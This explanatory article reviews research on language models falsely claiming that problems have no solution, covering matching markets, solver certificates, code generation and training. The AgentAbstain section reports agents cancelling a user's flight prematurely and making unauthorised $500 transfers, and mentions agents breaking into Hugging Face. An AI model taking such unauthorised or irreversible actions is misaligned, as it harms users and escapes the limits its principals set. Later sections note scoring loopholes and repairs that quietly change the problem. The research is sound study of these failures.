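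Even a paired test depends on correct labels. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 7 involved broken tasks. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. An agent that replied "this cannot be done" would have been right, but the benchmark would have counted the reply as a failure. Benchmarks can also label feasible tasks as infeasible. Cheng and colleagues had people check 283 of their supposedly infeasible tasks. The checkers confirmed 94.7%, and some of the rest could be done with another tool. When false-claim rates are only a few percent, bad labels could account for a noticeable part of them.

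### When is a false "none" the better mistake?

The hospital could check an assignment before using it, but an agent that acts as it goes may do harm before it finds out that its plan is impossible. In one *AgentAbstain* task, a user asked to change a flight but gave contradictory requirements for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. In another task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing.

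Persistence can also do harm outside tests. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's investigation listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns.

Whether to lean towards "none" depends on the costs. Let *A* be the cost of acting on an impossible plan, *B* the cost of giving up on a feasible one, and *q* the probability that the task is infeasible. Giving up is cheaper on average when *qA* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, which means when

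*q* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the person should give up when infeasibility is more likely than not. The threshold falls to a 10% chance of infeasibility if acting on an impossible plan is nine times as harmful as giving up on a solvable problem, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true. A quick check before acting lowers *A*, because it catches most impossible plans before they do harm, and so weakens the case for giving up.

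The prior affects this choice through *q*. With a 10% prior, giving up before any claim is the better choice only if *A* is more than 9 times *B*. A claim by GPT-5.2 about a small market lowers that threshold to *B*/2.2, so giving up makes sense even if wrongly giving up is the worse mistake, as long as it is less than 2.2 times as bad. A claim about a large market lowers the threshold only to 8.7 times *B*. A cautious person might still give up on the large market, but mainly because of *A*, *B* and the prior rather than the claim.

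The same reasoning applies to choosing between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost identical paired scores in *AgentAbstain*, 59.5% and 59.4%, but they make different mistakes. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and 65.4% of those it should decline. Opus 4.7 correctly handled 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only one of the 17 models that did better on the tasks it should decline. If 10% of tasks should be declined, Opus 4.7 is the better choice only when a mistake on one of those is more than about nine times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary task. If half should be declined, it is the better choice when a mistake on one of those is even slightly more harmful.

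Acting on an impossible plan can cause harm, so an agent has reason to hold back, but it can do that without claiming that no plan exists. It can confirm that a replacement flight is available before it cancels the old one, or report that it has found no safe way to proceed and ask what to do. Either step prevents the harm and leaves the user free to keep looking.

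## What makes these claims more reliable?

A claim that no solution exists is most reliable when it comes with evidence that someone else can check. Letting a model write code or try again, or training it on unsolvable problems, can reduce its errors, but without such evidence the user still has to trust the claim.

### Asking for a certificate

A blocking pair is a certificate that a matching is unstable, and a stable matching is a certificate that one exists. A claim that nothing exists needs a different kind of evidence. For linear constraints, an ordinary solver can supply it. Take these three:

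1. *x* + *y* ≥ 10
2. *x* ≤ 4
3. *y* ≤ 5

Adding constraints 2 and 3 gives *x* + *y* ≤ 9, which contradicts constraint 1, so no solution exists. Dropping any one of the three allows a solution: *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 without constraint 1, *x* = 5 and *y* = 5 without constraint 2, or *x* = 4 and *y* = 6 without constraint 3.

An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but could if any one were dropped. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi can find one efficiently. They can also allow each constraint to be broken for a penalty and look for the repair with the lowest total penalty. In this example, a total violation of 1 is enough, such as raising the limit on *x* from 4 to 5.

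A model can contain several such conflicts. If a fourth constraint requires *x* ≥ 6, it conflicts with constraint 2, and the two form another IIS. Dropping constraint 3 is then not enough to make the remaining constraints feasible.

If linear constraints conflict, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. This is Farkas' lemma, and the weights are the certificate. In the example every weight is 1. The lemma does not cover variables that must be whole numbers, as *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The equation 2*x* + 2*y* = 5 has no whole-number solution because the left side is always even, but *x* = *y* = 1.25 satisfies it, so no weighted sum can give a contradiction. An IIS still narrows down where the conflict lies in such a problem, but someone has to prove that its constraints conflict.

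| Claim | Evidence | Work needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| This matching is unstable | A blocking pair | Look up two agents' preferences |
| A stable matching exists | The matching | Check *n*(*n* − 1) pairs |
| This matching is stable | Usually nothing shorter than the full check | Check *n*(*n* − 1) pairs |
| No super stable matching exists | The deletions in Irving's algorithm, ending in an empty list | Check at most *n*² deletions |
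| These linear constraints conflict | The weights | Add up the constraints |
| No colouring or whole-number solution exists | No short certificate known for every case | Possibly a very long proof or a full search |

In matching markets, a user can run Irving's algorithm instead of using a certificate. The problems in the last row are harder, though some instances have a short proof. For example, four points all joined to one another prove that a graph needs more than three colours.

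Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, use a similar shortcut for minor embedding, the task of fitting a network of variables onto a quantum computer's chip. Each variable occupies a connected chain of qubits, the chip's basic units, and two linked variables need chains that touch. Suppose that a chain may have at most three qubits and each qubit has at most six links. The three qubits have at most 18 link ends between them. Holding the chain together takes two links, which use up four ends and leave 14. A variable with 15 neighbours therefore proves that no embedding exists. For chains of up to *L* qubits with at most Δ links each, the limit is

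*L*(Δ − 2) + 2.

A network that passes this test may still have no embedding. Using such tests and up to a minute of Gurobi per instance, the researchers proved 4,816 of 20,000 instances infeasible and found embeddings for 5,281. Nearly half remained unresolved, so accepting only certified claims would often leave the user without an answer.

### Letting the model write code

Hosseini and colleagues also let models write and run programs for the strict core and for super stability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on feasible instances, then on infeasible ones. Each figure comes from only ten instances, and timeouts count as wrong.

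| Model and requirement | *n* = 10 | *n* = 30 | *n* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, strict core | 100 / 100 | 90 / 70 | 100 / 30 |
| GPT-5.2, super stable | 100 / 100 | 90 / 90 | 0 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strict core | 100 / 100 | 0 / 70 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, super stable | 90 / 100 | 30 / 100 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict core | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, super stable | 20 / 70 | 0 / 60 | not tested |

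Code removed most of GPT-5.2's collapse at *n* = 30. Without code, the model wrongly answered "none" on up to 28 of 30 feasible instances for super stability. With code, it got 9 of 10 right, so it made at most one false claim. The Wilson interval for one in ten is 2% to 40%, well below the 79% to 98% for 28 in 30.

At *n* = 10, GPT-5.2 and Claude usually wrote programs that tried a textbook algorithm, checked the result, and went through every possible answer if the check failed. That search is practical because there are only 3,628,800 complete matchings. If it finishes without finding a solution, none exists. At *n* = 30, the same search would take about 8 million billion years on a computer that checked a billion matchings per second.

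#### A search that can only succeed

For the strict core in larger markets, GPT-5.2's programs ran Top Trading Cycles again and again with random tie-breaking until an allocation passed the check. Every allocation that such a program returns has been verified, which explains the perfect score on feasible instances at *n* = 50. However, it cannot prove that the strict core is empty. If each run finds a solution with probability *s*, the chance that *r* runs all fail is

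(1 − *s*)ʳ.

A long run of failures doesn't establish that there is no solution, because nobody knows in advance the chance *s* that a single attempt succeeds. A thousand failures in a row would almost never happen if *s* were 1%, but would happen 99.9% of the time if *s* were one in a million. At *n* = 50, the random search on infeasible instances ran out of time.

Claude's programs for super stability at *n* = 30 also relied on random tries, and often reported that no solution existed when those tries failed. They were right on all ten infeasible instances but solved only three of the ten feasible ones. Gemini's programs usually had no checking step, and at *n* = 30 they often reported that no super stable matching existed, whether or not one did. A program can therefore repeat the default-to-empty bias if it treats a failed search as proof that no solution exists.

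A program can avoid falsely claiming that no solution exists by reporting "search exhausted" separately from "search stopped". GPT-5.2's usual method for super stability at *n* = 30 allows this distinction. It fixed some pairs, determined what they ruled out, and backtracked at dead ends. If such a search is correct and covers every branch without finding a solution, that proves none exists.

#### One missing step at fifty agents a side

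GPT-5.2 tried to implement Irving's algorithm at *n* = 50 but left out the step where an agent holding several tied proposals drops them all. A market with three agents on each side and one tie shows why the omission matters.

| Agent | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A1 | B1, B2, B3 |
| A2 | B1, B3, B2 |
| A3 | B2, B1, B3 |
| B1 | A3, then A1 and A2 tied |
| B2 | A1, A3, A2 |
| B3 | A1, A2, A3 |

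A1 and A2 both propose to B1, and A3 proposes to B2. In the correct algorithm, B1 deletes both A1 and A2. A1 then proposes to B2, who prefers A1 to A3 and deletes A3. A3 then proposes to B1, and A2 proposes to B3. The resulting matching, A1–B2, A2–B3, A3–B1, is super stable.

Without the missing step, the proposals stop after the first round. Every A-agent has a B-agent holding its proposal, but B1 holds two and B3 holds none. A program that detects that this is not a valid matching may report that no solution exists. If it loops until everyone has exactly one partner, it will never stop. This could explain some of the timeouts at *n* = 50, because a correct version has at most 2,500 pairs to delete and should finish in well under a second.

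Hosseini and colleagues report in their main text that most of GPT-5.2's replies at *n* = 50 timed out, and that the few that didn't called feasible instances infeasible. This fits the scores better than their statement in an appendix that the faulty program made false claims of non-existence on every instance of that size. The appendix statement cannot be literally true, because "none exists" is correct on an infeasible instance. A program that always gave that answer would score 100% on those instances, but GPT-5.2 scored 10%.

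On that reading, GPT-5.2 correctly answered "none" on one of the ten infeasible instances, and most or all of the other nine timed out. It scored 0% on the ten feasible instances, but the paper doesn't separate timeouts from false claims, so the false-claim rate there could be lower than 100%.

A user could catch this kind of bug by running the generated program on a few hundred tiny markets and comparing its answers with a full enumeration. That test doesn't prove the program correct, but it takes little compute, and the bug above can appear with only three agents on each side.

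Code did not help with questions that lack information. The models got every unanswerable question about bundles and rankings wrong, because they wrote their own assumptions into the program.

### Sending wrong answers back

In the feedback experiment described earlier, retries helped with the strict core but barely helped with super stability. When a model wrongly answered "none exists", the checker had no violation to point out and could only reply that a solution did exist.

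That reply reveals that a solution exists, which the model was supposed to determine itself. A program that always answered "none" first would be right on every infeasible instance, and the test would end there. On feasible instances, it would be told that a solution exists and get two more tries. Its final answers could then include every correct "none" and no false ones, even though it cannot tell feasible instances from infeasible ones. Scores after feedback therefore don't measure that ability. Outside a test, nobody could send that message without already knowing that a solution exists.

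The feedback was also uneven. When a model returned a matching for an infeasible instance, the checker listed the blocking pairs but did not report that no matching would work. The model could therefore keep trying to repair the matching until it ran out of attempts.

If a model had to list its deletions as a certificate for the answer "none", a program could check the list and identify the first deletion that Irving's rules do not justify. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this.

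### Training on problems without solutions

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to output either a solution or "no", and tested it on minor embedding and on colouring graphs with three colours. They trained it on 10,000 examples of each problem, about half of them infeasible. Each cell below gives three percentages: the detection rate, the false-claim rate and, in parentheses, the share of feasible instances for which the model gave a valid solution.

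| Model | Minor embedding | Three colours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 / 38.8 (8.6) | 99.8 / 94.1 (4.4) |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 100 / 45.0 (31.2) | 100 / 71.7 (24.3) |
| Trained model, one try | 99.0 / 2.0 (11.2) | 82.3 / 16.2 (2.3) |
| Trained model, best of eight | 99.8 / 0 (23.4) | 81.9 / 4.2 (6.8) |

Here the researchers did measure errors on feasible instances. The false-claim rates above are 100% minus the models' accuracy on those instances, so they are upper limits if malformed replies also counted as errors. On colouring, discrimination was 6 points for GPT-5.2, 28 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and 78 for the trained model with eight tries.

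The model tries each problem eight times, and a checker accepts any valid solution, even if every other try ended in "no". If no try produces a valid solution, the final answer is "no" only when more than half of the tries ended in "no". This rule lowered the false-claim rate on colouring from 16.2% to 4.2% and barely changed the detection rate.

The trained model became much better at saying whether a solution exists than at finding one. With eight tries, it correctly called 95.8% of the colourable graphs colourable, but gave a valid colouring for only 6.8%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning called far fewer of them colourable, but it usually gave a valid colouring when it did. A program can check a colouring quickly, so the trained model's wrong colourings are easier to catch than a false claim that no colouring exists.

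The model gives no certificate when it answers "no", so how far that answer can be trusted depends on how closely new problems resemble the training data. The infeasible embedding examples included only problems that a quick test or a solver could prove infeasible within the time limit. A model trained on them might learn obvious signs of infeasibility, such as a variable with too many neighbours, and miss subtler conflicts. On new types of network and chip, the model's detection rate for embedding fell from 99.8% to 75.6%, though its false-claim rate was still only 0.2%.

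An ordinary search could have refuted more than nine in ten of GPT-5.2's false claims that a graph was uncolourable. Wang and colleagues also ran a local search that changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints. From a random start, with 30 seconds per graph, it coloured 95% of the colourable graphs. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had called up to 94% of the same graphs uncolourable. Starting the search from the trained model's flawed colourings raised its success rate to 98.6%.

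### Connecting the model to a solver

A language model can also translate a problem into constraints and have a conventional program solve them. If the solver works correctly, a result of "infeasible" proves that no solution meets those constraints, but the model may have translated the problem incorrectly. For example, if a factory can ship 20 tonnes a day and the model enters 20 kilograms, the solver could report that the orders cannot be met even though the factory can meet them.

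*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an open-source system that interviews a business user, collects the data and writes code for a solver. If the solver returns "infeasible", the system treats this as a fault in the code and asks the language model to rewrite it, up to a set number of times. That makes sense when the cause is mixed-up units, but when the user's requirements really do conflict, a rewrite can succeed only by changing the problem. Xie proposes, as future work, using an IIS to help tell a badly written optimization model from an impossible problem. The tests measure overall accuracy, such as 75% on a set of industrial problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not how often the system wrongly reports that a feasible problem has no solution.

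*Solver-in-the-Loop* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tests a language model on linear programs that a solver has already found infeasible. The researchers made these by introducing an error, such as a reversed inequality, into working programs. In one, the minimum requirements add up to 110 but the capacity is 100. The model sees the irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and edits the constraints. The solver checks the program again after each edit.

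A later version of this work, *ORLoopBench*, reports that a trained model with 8 billion parameters repaired 95.3% of linear programs within five steps, compared with 92.4% for the best commercial model. In the January version, the best commercial model repaired 86.2%, so the trained model's lead fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.9. The January tests used 450 problems per model. If the later tests did too, the smaller gap could be due to chance.

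These scores don't measure false infeasibility claims. Every repair task starts with an infeasible program that has a known fix, so no model has the chance to call a feasible program infeasible. The test also has no problems where the right response is to tell the user that the requirements conflict.

Rewarding a system for restoring feasibility could encourage the opposite error, where it gets a solution by changing the problem. In the example with *x* and *y*, changing the 10 to a 9 makes the program feasible, but the person needed 10. *ORLoopBench* found that when models rewrote a whole program, the result could be feasible but solve the wrong problem. *OptiRepair* (2026) therefore also checks whether a repaired supply-chain model makes operational sense.

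A correct final figure doesn't show that the solver received the right constraints. *ORSMT* (2026) describes a program that returned the expected optimum of 623 even though it required *b* ≥ *p* where the written model required *p* ≥ *b*. The solution satisfied both versions, so the usual checks passed. The researchers found the error by searching for points that one version allows and the other forbids. The same comparison could help with a false claim of infeasibility, since a point that satisfies the written model but not the program shows that the program is too strict.

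### How to test a system

Someone who wants to know whether to trust a system's claims can test it as follows.

1. Build matched pairs of feasible and infeasible instances that differ by a small edit, so that surface features don't give away the answer. Use a trusted algorithm or a certificate to label them.
2. Include several sizes, up to the largest that the system will face in use. GPT-5.2's results at *n* = 10 gave no warning of its results at *n* = 30.
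3. Run every instance with and without permission to answer that no solution exists, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
4. Sort the replies into valid solutions, wrong solutions, malformed answers, "none exists", "I found none" or "I cannot tell", and timeouts.
5. Report the detection rate and the false-claim rate for each size and prompt, along with the share of feasible instances solved. Give the timeouts separately for feasible and infeasible instances.
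6. If the system uses code or feedback, score its first answer as well as its last, and don't let the feedback reveal whether a solution exists.

The number of feasible instances limits how low a false-claim rate the test can establish. If the system makes no false claims on *m* feasible instances, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

*z*² / (*m* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

If a model makes no false claims on 30 instances, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as 11%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 73 instances without a false claim, and lowering it to 1% takes 381. Each combination of instance size and prompt needs that many instances of its own, because a low rate on small instances doesn't carry over to large ones.
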